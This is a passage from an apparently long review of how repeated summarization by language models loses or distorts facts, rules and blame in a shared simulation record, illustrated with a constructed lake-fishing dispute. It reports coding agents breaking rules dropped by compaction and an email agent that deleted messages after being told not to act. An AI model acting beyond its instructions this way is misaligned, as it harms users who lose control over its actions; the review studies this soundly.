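All five model chains did better than the human chains on entailment and closeness in meaning, although Compound Beta's lead on closeness was negligible. Only LLaMA3 and Mistral-Saba did better than the human chains on shared wording. The models also did better on the dataset's own three metrics, which measure drift, uncertainty and unsupported content, except that Mistral-Saba did worse than people on uncertainty.

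Entailment, like FActScore, does not penalize omissions. In the constructed example, "Four villages shared a lake" would score well because it follows from the log, even though it omits the betrayal. Compound Beta had the highest entailment and the lowest overlap in wording. Acharjee and colleagues take this as a sign that it captured the core meaning in other words, but a vague summary could produce the same two scores.

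The paper also contradicts itself. It concludes that model-only chains drift the most, but its results table shows otherwise. Its limitations section mentions only LLaMA3-8B, although the table covers five models. The table is the more detailed evidence, but the comparison with people needs a rerun before anyone relies on it.

Chains that mixed a person and a model had entailment scores of 0.80 and 0.82, higher than most others in the table. But they had only two steps, which may explain the higher scores.

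Five steps are also too few to forecast a long run, because the first summary and later rewrites can lose facts at different rates. If the fifth summary retains 60% of a paragraph's facts, the first summary could have kept 60% and the later ones lost nothing, or the first could have kept 74% and each later one 95% of what remained. After 50 passes, the record would retain 60% of the facts in the first case and 6% in the second. Scores for every step would distinguish these cases, but Acharjee and colleagues report only one figure per chain.

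### How the instruction changes the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, includes a rerun of a rumour chain that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. Fifteen agents passed on a message one after another, with 20 starting texts and five runs of each. Liu and colleagues had told the agents to transmit the message "as accurately as possible". The rerun kept that version and added two others, one with no instruction about accuracy and one with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. A language tool scored how similar each message was in meaning to the starting text.

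Similarity fell significantly faster without the request for accuracy. The reported coefficient is 0.011, and if that is a difference per transmission, it would add up to about 0.15 by the end of the chain. The auditors found no significant difference between saying nothing about accuracy and asking for inaccuracy (p = 0.079). This doesn't show that the two conditions are equal, and since the p-value is close to the usual threshold, a larger experiment might well find a difference.

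The auditors count the request for accuracy as steering because it hides how the agents would retell a story without it. For record keeping, the result is encouraging, since one sentence in the prompt slowed the loss. A published fidelity figure therefore applies to a model and a prompt together. Perez and colleagues told their models to preserve the meaning in the "rephrase" chains, and Mohamed and colleagues asked for all of the original meaning in their standard prompt. A simulation whose prompt just says "summarize what has happened so far" would probably do worse than either, other things being equal.

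Similarity scores can also make a chain of rewrites look faithful when most of the details an agent would need are gone. The library articles still had a similarity of about 0.78 to the originals after losing two thirds of their marked facts.

In translation too, more of the content survived when the prompt was tighter. Mohamed and colleagues compared a bare request to translate, their standard prompt, and a prompt that also forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail. They also varied temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. Near zero, Llama's factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two iterations and then held steady. At 1.0, it fell fastest and kept falling. Both tests used 30 news articles and one small model, and the results appear as curves without a summary number, so they are better evidence for the direction of each effect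 than for its size.

The stability at low temperature probably depends on the text being fixed. Once the model reaches a version that it reproduces exactly, the text stops changing. In a running simulation, new events change the input every round, so the model may never reach such a version.

### Do newer models lose less?

Much of this evidence comes from old models. Perez and colleagues used models released in 2023 and 2024. Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters from the same two years, and LLaMA3-8B in TransTrace is from 2024. Even the 2026 rerun of the rumour chain used a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024.

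Two experiments from 2026 use newer models, although neither repeats an older design exactly, and their results seem to disagree. Gemini 3.0 Flash lost two thirds of the facts in the library article, but Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found almost no loss with DeepSeek-v4-flash. Zeng wrote short work briefs, each containing twelve invented facts such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, and had the model pass them on six times in each of five formats. After the sixth pass, at least 97.3% of the facts were still correct in every format. In free prose, the loss between the first and sixth pass was 0.4 percentage points. If that rate continued, the loss after 50 passes would be about 4%.

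The instructions explain much of the contrast. Zeng told the model to reissue the complete brief, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts and let the model choose them. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used far longer chains, but length can't be the whole reason, because hedges and claims began to vanish at the first step. Zeng argues that heavy loss requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. On the same briefs, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 kept only 61% to 82% of the facts after six passes, which supports the point about weak models.

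Newer models seem able to copy a short text many times with little damage, at least when they are prompted to keep everything. A summarizer with a length limit has to choose what to leave out, and that choice still causes loss. The library chains are therefore the more relevant warning for a shared record that must stay short, even though their prompt set no length limit.

Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the chains that used the small model, the wrong name remained three passes later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. A more reliable summarizer would not correct an error such as "B paid a fine" once it was in the record.

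### What a fixed text leaves out

In all these experiments, the source is complete before the first rewrite. Once a model has condensed it, later passes can copy the result almost word for word and still obey the instruction. In a running record, later passes must also fit in new events, which leaves less space for old ones. The library chains may have levelled off at about nine facts partly because no new events were added.

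TransTrace imposed a length limit, but each chain had only one paragraph to fit within it. In a simulation, dozens of events share the limit, and what happens to one depends on the others. Ghafouri and Ferrara came closest to testing this, using arguments instead of events. They passed on a text containing four arguments about a housing proposal, and also passed on each argument alone. The environmental argument kept 34% of its key concepts alone and 14% in the shared text. In a similar test about a controversial campus speaker, the free-speech argument kept 18% alone and 27% in the shared text. Across both topics, arguments that the researchers had classed beforehand as strong kept more of their content in shared texts than weak ones did (25% against 14%). B's broken promise might therefore survive well among routine catches and badly in a round when another village poisons the lake, so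 a retention rate measured on one event at a time could be too high or too low.

The models in these chains also have nothing to gain from one version over another. Zeng made the task slightly more realistic by having the stronger model analyse what was most urgent before passing the brief on, which changed the share of surviving facts by less than two percentage points, but this still gave the model no stake in which facts survived. In the lake example, B benefits if the others forget round 12, C benefits if they remember it, and both can write about it in every later round. The summarizer then receives rival accounts of the same event and has to favour one, combine them or report the disagreement, a choice that never arises when the chain starts from one agreed text.

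## Measured losses when new events keep arriving

Four studies from 2026 examine memories that models rewrite as work continues. Three of them each test a single agent: a personal assistant, a solver of puzzles and household tasks, and a programmer. Only E²Sim has several actors in one world. Most of the figures below therefore apply to a shared record only by analogy, although the rewriting procedure is often the same.

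### Facts planted in the first eight sessions

AgingBench, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, gives an assistant 50 sessions of conversation with one simulated user, about 122,000 tokens in all. Most of the text is ordinary talk, such as discussion of meal plans, but a generator inserts short exchanges that contain facts with a known answer. In one history, the user gives their library membership number, 46912, while trying to book a study room. Later the user mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's, which the assistant could confuse with the user's own.

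All these facts appear in the first eight sessions. The program freezes the memory at ten checkpoints, from session 8 to session 50, and tests it on the same eight facts each time. A fixed rule compares each answer with the key, and a separate search checks whether the correct value is still in the memory. Nearly all the questions can be answered from the text, and a strong model that read the whole history got 99% of them right.

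Two of the ten memory systems work much like a shared record. The Summarize system rewrites its memory in place after every session. The Consolidating system keeps the latest session word for word and folds older ones into a summary. Both summaries are limited to 2% of the word count of the history they cover, so they grow as the run goes on. In one example, the Summarize memory grew from 340 words at session 8 to 1,943 at session 50.

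The table gives the share of planted facts missing from memory at session 50, averaged over 18 histories (12 for Claude Haiku 4.5).

| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Consolidating | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Raw passages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

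The first two systems prompt the model to keep every name, number and date, and the latest value of anything that changed. A similar instruction preserved nearly all the facts in Zeng's short briefs. Here the model also had to fit a new session within a word limit each time, and six of the eight combinations lost more than half of the facts.

Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more than Haiku 4.5 under both rewriting systems, and GPT-6 Luna produced the worst result in the table. To isolate the effect of the model that maintains the memory, Zhu and colleagues replaced that model at session 30 and compared the outcome with a run that kept the original. When Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the memory lost a further 64% of the facts it had held at session 8. Upgrading the summarizing model halfway through a long run is therefore likely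 to change how the record behaves, possibly for the worse.

The notebook is a list of separate notes. After each session, the model adds, deletes or rewrites individual notes instead of rewriting the whole text. The notebook lost less than a fifth of the facts with three of the four models. However, it has no word limit, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the difference came from editing single notes or from having more room.

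These facts are easier to check than the history of a dispute. Each is a name or number that the user states about their own life, and it stays true. A record of a broken promise would have to preserve several such items and how they relate to one another. But the assistant's user never mentions the old facts again, while the villages on the lake might.

### What stores of raw passages lose instead

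The systems in the last row of the table save the conversation itself and search it when a question comes in. Their figure is 0% because they never rewrite what they have saved. Their failures appear when the assistant answers. Between sessions 8 and 50, accuracy on the planted facts fell by 20 to 37 percentage points, although every correct value was still in the store. Other people's library numbers and favourite brands had crowded out the correct values.

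Such mistakes are hard to notice. With GPT-4o-mini, the assistant rarely answered "unknown" and increasingly gave somebody else's value. The prompt discouraged "unknown" as an answer, so an assistant in ordinary use might give it more often. In the lake simulation, the equivalent would be a confident statement that B took 18 tonnes in round 12, when that was D's catch in round 30.

Outdated values cause even more errors. Some facts in AgingBench change repeatedly, such as which shared office the user works from. At session 50, the two raw-passage systems gave an outdated value for 52% to 70% of these facts. The test is severe, since each changing fact has 24 versions in 50 sessions. In separate runs of 200 sessions, the simpler system, with GPT-6 Luna as the reader, gave the current value 97% of the time when there had been six versions, 53% with twenty and 32% with thirty.

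Putting the whole history in the prompt helped the model give the current value, which it still got right 83% of the time after thirty versions. It did not help the model count how many times the value had changed, and accuracy on that question fell from 92% with six versions to 6% with thirty. A simulation that needs to know how often a village has broken an agreement should have the program count the breaches as they happen.

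The Consolidating system has nearly the opposite profile. It gave an outdated version for only 4% to 25% of the changing facts. That figure is low partly because an answer of "unknown" does not count as outdated, but the system did track the latest values better than it kept the facts that never changed. A lake record with this profile would show the current quota but omit the promise in round 12.

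Some models need no memory system for a history of this length. With all 122,000 tokens in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, and GPT-6 Luna answered 94%. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 93% at session 8 to 8% at session 50.

### Rules that disappear from a programmer's summaries

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied coding agents that work alone for hours in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). When such an agent's context reaches a set number of tokens, the program replaces it with a summary the model writes. Programmers call this form of in-place rewriting compaction.

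In one of their tests, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a command-line program that it can run but whose source it can't read. The first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The message appears once, so after a compaction a rule stays in the agent's context only if the summary restates it. The summarizing prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

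On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary stated each rule. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had counted a rule as present and the researcher had not, so the true loss is probably a little higher.

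The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of three | Summaries with no rule left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

These differences also affect the shape of the curve. With the lowest token limit, Opus wrote about five summaries per run, GPT-5.4 about fifteen and Codex about 28. The thirtieth summaries therefore come mostly from models that leave out more rules from the start. Some of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 must come from this change in the mix of models, so the pooled curve probably exaggerates how fast any one model's record decays.

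### Why the task scores hardly move

Salle and colleagues varied the token limit from 160,000 to 380,000. At the lowest limit, the two GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run, while at the highest no model averaged more than two. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, which suggests that the lost information did little harm to their work. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse at the lowest limit on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers. It scored 0.38, compared with about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 and above. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat, and the results on PostTrainBench, where agents train small models, were too noisy to interpret.

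The scores are stable because most of what the agent needs is on disk. If a summary omits the name of a function, the agent can open the file and find it. No file contains the ban on using the internet, and the tests that grade the finished program don't check whether the agent obeyed it. A summary can therefore omit all three rules without lowering the score.

Many simulations likewise store some information as numbers and the rest only as text. In the lake example, the program would store the fish stock and each village's money as numbers, which rewriting the summary can't change. Promises, threats and reasons would exist only in the text. A researcher who judges a run by its total catch could therefore get a normal-looking result even if the record had lost every promise.

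In real conversations, summaries also lose instructions about how to behave more often than specifications of what to build. Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary lost 19% of them, or 24.5% when a model from a different family did the judging. The summaries lost 6% of the specifications of what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch. B's promise to take only 10 tonnes is most like these limits.

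It is still unclear whether agents break a rule more often when a summary drops it. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it. The first rate is about twice the second, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In the recorded sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again and 26 of 137 preserved ones, which is also inconclusive. Ten of the twelve Opus runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction, when the agent still had the full instructions.

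Salle and colleagues also compared five ways of shortening the context, all at the limit of 160,000 tokens. The PaperBench scores were:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes the summary | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also clear old tool outputs | close to baseline | close to baseline | close to baseline |
| Also save the full context to a file | close to baseline | close to baseline | about 0.24 |
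| Remove the model's reasoning before summarizing | no drop | 0.43 | no drop |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method clearly beat the default on any of the three tests, and on ProgramBench the choice of method made no significant difference. The comparison used two runs per task and three papers, too few to detect a modest improvement. It also ranks methods by task score, so a method that preserved every rule would not rank higher for it.

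The third row is the most surprising, because the saved file means that in principle the procedure loses nothing. The summary tells the agent where the file is, but the agent has to decide to open it. An agent that no longer knows there was a rule has little reason to look for one. A simulation that saves its raw log but never makes anyone consult it may benefit just as little. The two substitutions that caused losses, using Haiku's summaries and removing reasoning, did so only for some models, so a method that works with one agent model needs to be retested with the next.

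### Updating in steps or all at once

Every method in the coding runs updates repeatedly, so those runs can't show how much of the loss comes from repeated updating. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the material the same and changing only the update schedule. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. In these puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its prompt. Its accuracy dropped from 100% to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, but it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one pass.

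The paper reports its main result inconsistently. In the abstract, GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of the puzzles, but the body gives a 46% failure rate in some places and 54% accuracy in another. An accuracy of 52.6% means ten of 19 puzzles solved and about 47% failed, so the abstract seems to give the success rate as the failure rate.

The sample is only nineteen puzzles, and they were chosen because the model had solved all of them, so accuracy could only fall. But selection alone doesn't explain the loss on this set, since it did not lower accuracy in the one-pass test. Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The drop between the first and tenth rounds is the most convincing evidence, because choosing puzzles by their results without memory can't explain a decline that came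 later.

On other tasks, the memory improved performance at first and then reduced it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, no better than without memory. Newer models that could inspect, revise and delete their own memory showed a similar pattern over 400 steps of the puzzle task. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still a net gain.

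A faulty lesson can thus be worse than none, and the same may be true of a shared record. A village that reads about resolved tensions might not ask for a guarantee it would have wanted had it known nothing about B's past.

Part of the damage came from lessons that had lost the conditions under which they applied. A rule that held for one family of puzzles became general advice, which misled the model on another family. In a record of events, "B overfishes when prices are about to fall" could similarly become "B overfishes". Zhang and colleagues also let agents keep a solved example unchanged, delete it or turn it into a lesson. The agents mostly kept the examples, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every time. Agents did equally well with lesson-writing turned off.

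### Where the survival model fits

The loss of rules in ProgramBench comes close to the survival model with a separate first pass, w · q^(k−1). The first summary kept 69% of the rules, which gives w. The decline from the first to the tenth summary then implies a q of about 0.93, and those two values predict the rest of the curve:

| Summary | Rules missing, measured | Rules missing, predicted |
|---|---|---|
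| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 (fitted) |
| 10th | 1.93 | 1.93 (fitted) |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.26 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 2.76 |

Treating the first pass separately matters because applying its loss to every later summary would predict almost no rules left by the tenth. But only two points test the model, and the changing mix of agents could have produced part of its agreement with them.

AgingBench allows a second estimate. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the Consolidating system answered 91% of the fact questions correctly at session 8 and 8% at session 50. If accuracy fell at a constant rate over those 42 sessions, the system kept about 94% of its correct answers from one session to the next. The same calculation for four GPT models gives 93% to 95%, although their accuracy at session 8 ranged from 39% to 78%. The models differed much more in how much they got into the record early on than in how fast they lost it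 afterwards. These rates are based on correct answers, so some of the facts counted as lost were still in memory but the model failed to use them.

So the illustrative rate of 95% in the earlier tables was about right for at least this kind of memory. Assuming that every fact is equally likely to be lost is less safe. Zhu and colleagues traced one fact, the user's loyalty to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence, through the Summarize system with GPT-6 Luna. The line was 40% of the way through the text at session 8 and 93% of the way through at session 30. Between sessions 31 and 35, every rewrite was too long, even after a second attempt, so the program cut 159 to 630 words from the end. These cuts removed the mention of the brand. The fact had become more likely to be lost as it moved towards the end, whereas the simple model gives a fact the same chance of surviving each rewrite.

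The summary was allowed to grow in proportion to the history, so the text about the first eight sessions would still have fit at session 50, and the length limit did not force this loss. A program that cuts off the end of an overlong record can lose old facts that the model had kept, and fixing that requires changing the program.

The same fact disappeared from GPT-4o-mini's notebook in a different way. The model first recorded the brand as a shop. From session 12, the assistant named a neighbour's favourite brand instead, although the note was still there. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. The losses did not happen at a steady rate, so a tester who measured retention over the first 20 sessions would have had no warning of this deletion.

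Facts also tend to disappear together. For the Summarize system with GPT-6 Luna, the share of missing facts averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between histories. If each of the eight facts had survived or vanished independently, the standard deviation would have been about 18 points. Some histories may be harder to summarize, but a cut at the end of the text would have the same effect. The average can be a poor guide to a single run, because one run can keep most of its early facts while another with the same settings loses nearly all of them.

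The puzzle results also differ from the model in that they rise at some point, which a survival curve can't do. Those experiments measure how useful the memory is, which new lessons increase and rewriting reduces. A shared record probably behaves similarly early in a run, when agents have little history to work from.

### Ten actors over sixty days

E²Sim comes closest to the simulations that shared records serve. Gong and colleagues generated 60 days in the lives of ten people in four connected settings, with six time slots a day. Besides their own system they ran several simpler ones, and two of these differ only in how they present the past. In both, the model writes a day's actions for all ten actors at once. One version gives it the full history. The other gives it a summary that the model maintains, plus the records of the last three days. GPT-5.6 Luna generated the runs and, as a judge,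 scored them:

| Score | Full history | Summary and last three days |
|---|---|---|
| An actor's changes follow from its past (0–100) | 56.5 | 47.8 |
| Coordination is plausible (0–100) | 95.9 | 92.8 |
| Events develop coherently (0–100) | 71.3 | 84.6 |
| Events are open or closed as their history warrants (0–100) | 82.1 | 94.2 |
| Near-duplicate actions | 73.5% | 71.0% |

With the summary, the actors behaved less consistently with their own past, as expected if the summary had dropped or blurred it. But events developed more coherently, which is hard to explain by loss alone. The shorter text may have made the state of each project easier to find. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because each version ran only once, and the score for open and closed events is based on 7 events in one run and 13 in the other. None of these scores measures how many facts the summary retained.

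Repetition was about equally common in both versions, so summarizing didn't cause it. Gong and colleagues also observed that the model often failed to use relevant parts of the past when it had the whole history and explicit instructions to avoid earlier mistakes. A complete record therefore doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour, and a researcher who sees an actor forget a commitment can't assume that a rewrite removed it from the record.

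The paper's own system stores goals, plans, messages and facts about the world as separate entries, and tells an actor about a change only if that actor could have noticed it. It had far fewer near-duplicate actions (22.3%) and more events that the judge considered meaningful (21.4 per thousand turns, compared with 3.9 to 10.3 for the simpler systems). It scored 52.1 on whether an actor's changes follow from its past, lower than the version with the full history. The system also generates new goals and draws outcomes at random, so its results can't be attributed to its record-keeping.

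A seven-day comparison of E²Sim with Concordia suggests that information can be lost before anyone writes a summary. In one excerpt that Gong and colleagues selected, a product launch needs outside approval. In Concordia's account, the approvals and the launch arrive together, with no steps between them, while in E²Sim's account the approval is still pending because the bank has not replied. If the Game Master skips a step in its original event statement, the raw log also lacks that step, so comparing the log with the summary will not reveal the omission.

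## Which way the record errs about betrayals and motives

Retention rates measure how much of a record is lost, but not whether the errors make offenders look better or worse than they deserve. If the errors were random, they would go in each direction about equally often, and a researcher with forty runs could average them out. Errors that usually make offenders look better would remain after averaging and could make a whole set of simulated villages look more forgiving than they are.

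Repeated summarization may make harmful acts sound milder, lose details before it loses the gist, and replace the motives that agents stated with other plausible ones. Each of these errors can occur without the others, so each needs separate evidence. The evidence for all three is indirect, because the relevant experiments used news articles, short stories and chat logs, and none followed a betrayal through repeated summaries of a multi-agent history.

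### What people do to a story they retell

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method called serial reproduction in *Remembering* (1932). One participant read a text and later wrote it down from memory, the next read that version and did the same, and so on. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English participants found hard to follow. As participants retold it, the story became shorter and more conventional, and once it had reached a conventional form it changed little. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, mention one participant who turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts", which an English reader could understand. Participants also added reasons and connections missing from the original, which Bartlett called rationalization.

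In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used pictures instead of texts. One person described a projected scene to someone who couldn't see it, who passed the description on to a third person, and so on through six or seven people. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings (levelling). The few that remained became more prominent (sharpening), and details changed to fit what the tellers expected (assimilation). One picture showed a white man holding a razor while he talked to a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the chains that used it, someone put the razor in the Black man's hand.

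On the lake, levelling could help B by removing it from the account of round 12. Sharpening could hurt B by making the broken promise the only thing anyone remembers about it. Assimilation could help B by transferring the offence to D if D already has a bad reputation, but it would hurt B if B were the village with the bad reputation. The human experiments therefore give no general reason to expect softening. If anything, they suggest the opposite. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of work on cultural evolution, reports that human chains favour negative information over positive.

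People in these chains worked from memory, while a model has the whole previous summary in its prompt. A model therefore doesn't forget details as Bartlett's participants did, and loses them only by leaving them out or rewording them.

### Details, gist and forgotten rules

Models also level, or drop details, when they summarize and retell. The library article described earlier lost two thirds of its marked facts, and coding agents' summaries kept losing rules after the first compaction. Breithaupt and colleagues had an early version of ChatGPT retell 116 short stories in chains of three, with the same instructions that human retellers had received. ChatGPT did most of its shortening in the first retelling and afterwards mainly replaced words with synonyms. People kept changing the story, and 55% to 60% of the concepts in each human retelling were new.

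The gist of a text depends on what the summarizer takes the text to be about. In the library chains, the city's name survived every time, though it would ordinarily count as a detail, while most people's claims disappeared. B's broken promise is the gist of a report on the quarrel between B and C, but it may be a detail in a record meant to track the fish stock.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested text that matters a great deal without being what the task is about. They call it a side constraint, meaning an instruction from the user that limits how a model does its work and continues to apply later. They wrote 15 constraints, three of each type:

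| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do | Draft emails but don't send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

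The main tests placed one constraint at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, condensed the history to a few hundred tokens, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but that average includes two methods that only cut text without writing a summary and kept almost nothing. Results also varied widely. With a prompt that reserved a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of them in longer histories of web research and 7% in chats of similar length.

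Averaged over the three kinds of history, Process constraints survived least often with every method. Preference constraints tended to survive most often when a model wrote the summary, but even the best openly available model kept only 36% of them. The ranking is loose, since Action constraints sometimes did as badly as Process ones within a single kind of history, and Preference constraints led largely because of the research histories. With three constraints per type, one oddly worded example could also change the order.

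B's promise to take only 10 tonnes resembles an Action constraint, and an agreement to consult the neighbours before changing a limit would be a Process constraint. Like the user's instructions, these commitments may appear only once, have little to do with the current round, and matter again only when a relevant situation arises. A summarizer meant to keep the work going may well omit them.

The loss seems to come from this choice of what to keep, because models can find the constraints when that is their task. A small model that read each user message as it arrived and listed the constraints separately caught at least 90% of them in every setting. Telling the summarizer to preserve constraints helped less. In chats, that instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

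When a summary drops a constraint, the meaning of what remains can change. In another of the experiments, an agent was asked to review 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and was told "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before its context was condensed, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of these, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where it had kept it. The difference is large, but the 100 sessions shared only 20 summaries, so they are not independent trials.

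A grievance could be harder or easier to keep in a summary than a side constraint. It consists of several linked facts (who promised what to whom, and what happened then), and a summary that keeps only some of them can get the story wrong. But conflict may be the main plot of a simulation, and the injured party can bring the grievance up again. Repetition helped with constraints, whose retention rose quickly as the number of mentions in a history went from one to ten and levelled off at around thirty.

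Later details also survived more often. In histories of tool use, one model kept 36% of the constraints placed at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. If grievances behave similarly, the record is more likely to keep the complaints of a village that repeats them every few rounds than those of a village that complains once and waits for redress.

The best supported of the three errors is that summaries lose details before they lose the gist, as long as "gist" means whatever the summarizer is trying to keep track of. How well the summaries preserve C's grievance therefore depends partly on the prompt.

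### Do harmful acts become milder?

An early experiment with a language model suggests that harmful acts might be among the details that survive best. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 story material from transmission chain studies with people. Across five experiments, the model favoured content that was negative, related to threats, social, consistent with gender stereotypes, or biologically counterintuitive, as people have also done. A betrayal is both negative and social, so on this evidence it should outlast a routine catch.

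The result comes from a model that is now several generations old, and it concerns which content survives rather than who gets blamed. "Overfishing has damaged the lake" is negative and alarming, but it accuses nobody. Evidence about the emotional tone of retellings has the same limit. Human raters found the stories that ChatGPT retold for Breithaupt and colleagues about as happy or sad after three retellings as before, but a sad story can stay sad even if it no longer identifies who was at fault.

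A summary can also become more polite without changing who is blamed. Perez and colleagues saw toxicity fall towards zero, but toxicity measures rude language, so a model could lower the score by replacing "B cheated C" with "B broke its agreement with C".

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, measured blame itself. Three small commercial models rewrote about 2,000 news articles in two ways: as a summary a little over half as long as the article, and as a story of about 200 words told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a historian or a neutral observer. Models from the two families that had not written a text then compared it with the article. They looked for six kinds of distortion, three of which change who is responsible for what:

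- The person who did a harmful act disappears from it.
- Perpetrator and victim change places.
- A stated cause and its effect become two events that merely happened.

At least one judge found an unjustified distortion of this kind in about 7% of the summaries and 34% of the stories. Both judges agreed on a distortion in 0.4% of the summaries and 6.4% of the stories. Of the distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67% reduced the perpetrator's responsibility.

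The direction varied with the narrator. Neutral observers reduced the blame in 35 cases and increased it in 2, while bereaved relatives reduced it in 30 and increased it in 44. The figures for neutral observers are more worrying for a simulation, since a Game Master usually writes in that voice. But these figures come from stories, and the summaries had no narrators and too few clear distortions to show whether they tend to reduce or increase blame.

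Even a low rate of distortion per summary could matter if it applied to every rewrite. Suppose that each rewrite has the same probability of introducing such a distortion and that later rewrites never undo it. At 0.4% per rewrite, the rate when two judges must find the fault, 4% of texts would contain a distortion after 10 rewrites and 18% after 50. At 7%, the rate when one judge is enough, 52% would contain one after 10 rewrites and 97% after 50. This range is too wide for planning, and it comes entirely from the number of judges required.

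Pairs of judges differed in about 66% of the accountability judgments that involved the perpetrator, which matter most here, compared with 3% of the others. In one published example, both judges found the same broken link between cause and effect, but one thought it made the perpetrator look worse and the other thought it was neutral. Given this disagreement, the 67% figure supports a tendency rather than a precise rate.

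The stories were also shorter than the summaries (194 words on average, compared with 304), so some of the difference may come from compression rather than from the freedom to tell a story. A shared record compresses far more than these summaries did, and a prompt that asks the Game Master for a vivid account makes the record more like the stories. For both reasons, the rate for a typical record is probably higher than the rate for these summaries.

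Rewriting can also make a statement stronger. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework called SSGM for controlling what agents write to memory, illustrates drift with an invented example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite turns this into liking spicy food and the next into loving very spicy food, until the agent recommends wings made with ghost peppers. The paper leaves its hypotheses about drift for others to test. The first step in the example is an ordinary omission, because dropping the word "mild" leaves a stronger claim than the user made.

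The same kind of omission can help or hurt B. B looks better if a rewrite drops the promise, the victim or the sign that B planned the catch, and worse if it drops the small size of the excess, B's faulty scales or B's later repayment of C. Removing the condition about falling prices from a general lesson, so that only "B overfishes" remains, also makes the judgment harsher. The direction of the error therefore depends on which details an event has and which of them the summarizer treats as incidental.

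The evidence for softening is moderate for stories and weak for summaries, and it doesn't justify assuming that every error favours the offender. Mild descriptions may also become harsher, as in the two-state model of softening. A test that plants only betrayals can't settle the question because it would miss those changes.

### Four rewrites of round 12

The following constructed sequence combines several of these errors. Bold type marks the words that change the meaning.

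| Version | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | In round 12, B broke its promise to C to take 10 tonnes and took 25. B said it wanted to sell before prices fell. C fined B. | |
| Rewrite 1 | B **exceeded its 10-tonne limit**, taking 25 **to sell before prices fell**, and C fined it. | The promise to C becomes a limit, and B's stated reason becomes a fact. |
| Rewrite 2 | The 10-tonne limit **was exceeded**, and a fine **was imposed**. | Passive verbs remove B and C. The amount and the reason also disappear. |
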